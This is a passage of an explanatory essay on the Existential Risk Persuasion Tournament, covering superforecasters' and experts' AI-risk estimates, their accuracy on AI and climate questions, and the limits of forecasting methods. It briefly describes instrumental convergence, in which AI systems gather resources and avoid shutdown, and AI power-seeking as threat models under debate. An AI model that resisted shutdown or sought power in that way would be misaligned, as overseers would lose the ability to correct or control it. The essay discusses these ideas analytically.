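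Having many steps doesn't by itself make a risk negligible, because the total also depends on how likely each step is. Four steps with a 19% chance each give a total of 0.12%, while four with a 67% chance each give 20%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate Hadshar cites, multiplied 65%, 80%, 40% and 65% to get about a 14% chance that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in ways that do enormous damage. Yael also argued that the skeptics' reasoning can be applied in reverse, since avoiding extinction may require many things to go right.

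The concerned group started from a different precedent, which was that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, often led to the extinction of others, such as large mammals on most continents. On this view, humanity is in danger as soon as AI becomes much more capable than people. Many of the group also expected instrumental convergence, in which AI systems with very different goals pursue similar intermediate aims, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. A system pursuing these aims could destroy humanity without having that as its goal.

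This is a serious argument, but large mammals are an unrepresentative sample because many other species survived the spread of humans. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often extinctions had followed. People also design and test AI systems, whereas large mammals had no comparable control over humans.

Slow change may be normal, as the skeptics assumed, but they also expected AI to overtake humans in nearly all cognitive work within the century. The ordinary pace of history is a poor guide to what would follow such an unusual event.

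### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups did far better than educated members of the public. However, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains that individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many questions suited those rules because they concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen.

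Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so more. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

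The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. On all four questions, the experts gave the actual result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. This favors the experts, but less than four independent successes would, because the rapid improvement of language models affected all four results.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but superforecasters were closer. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also made the lower forecast for carbon capture, which progressed more slowly than either group expected. They seem to expect slower technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

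Forecasters' short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, though with only 38 questions, a modest relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. The superforecasters' record therefore gives little reason to prefer their low estimates, but their failure to foresee AI progress does not show that those estimates were too low.

The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term risk. That would be a more relevant test than accuracy over two or three years, though 2030 is still far from 2100.

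A forecaster can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating its danger. In 2023, the median skeptic gave a 20% probability on a question about whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030. AI now solves important open problems, as the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. But the median skeptic had put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved such problems and 0.10% if it did not, so by their own estimates this progress should hardly worry the skeptics. They spent only about ten minutes on each forecast, though, and may react differently now.

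### Which election-forecasting habits carry over

A contributor to the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* gives the superforecasters' 2022 estimates little weight because they came before ChatGPT and because superforecasters were originally selected for skill at near-term political questions, which may not extend to longer-term ones. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence on forecasting skill covers periods of two years or less. They also cite research led by Tetlock in which experts beat simple base rates over 25 years on some kinds of question, although their forecasts were much less accurate than over short periods. Some people may therefore have some skill at forecasting decades ahead, but that research concerned slow changes in world politics.

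Starting from a base rate is the forecasting habit that works least well for AI risk. An election forecaster can check a comparison against dozens of earlier races and see within months whether it was a good one. Nobody has a scored record of forecasts about species more intelligent than humans, so forecasters must rely mostly on argument to decide whether to compare AI to slow technological change or to the fate of the large mammals. Base rates are still useful for parts of the problem, such as how quickly businesses adopt a new technology.

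Updating works well wherever results keep coming in. In 2025 de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later he thought they were close to doing so. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be due to chance.

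Forecasters can also decide in advance what would change their minds about AI risk. The 2023 participants did this for more than 30 possible events, so anyone can later check whether their views change as they forecast. But these were conditional forecasts, which are harder to test than ordinary ones. Alexander (2026) raises a similar concern about AI forecasters in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. They now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but it is still unclear how well they do on other kinds, including conditional ones.

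Criticism from teammates probably improves forecasts of AI risk less than forecasts of elections. In the XPT, taking the median of many forecasts considerably improved accuracy on the questions that have been resolved, because individual errors partly canceled out. Errors shared by the whole group do not cancel out, so if most superforecasters wrongly expect technology to change slowly, consulting more of them will not correct the mistake.

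Feedback is the hardest thing to replace in forecasting AI risk. If humanity survives to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI will have a Brier score of about 0.00003 and the experts' 3% estimate will have 0.0018, both almost perfect. Survival would be only 1.03 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second. Even between the 0.12% and 20% that the 2023 groups gave for existential catastrophe, avoiding one would favor the skeptics by only 1.25 to 1. By comparison, Trump's nomination favored Beugoms's forecast over Silver's by about eleven to one.
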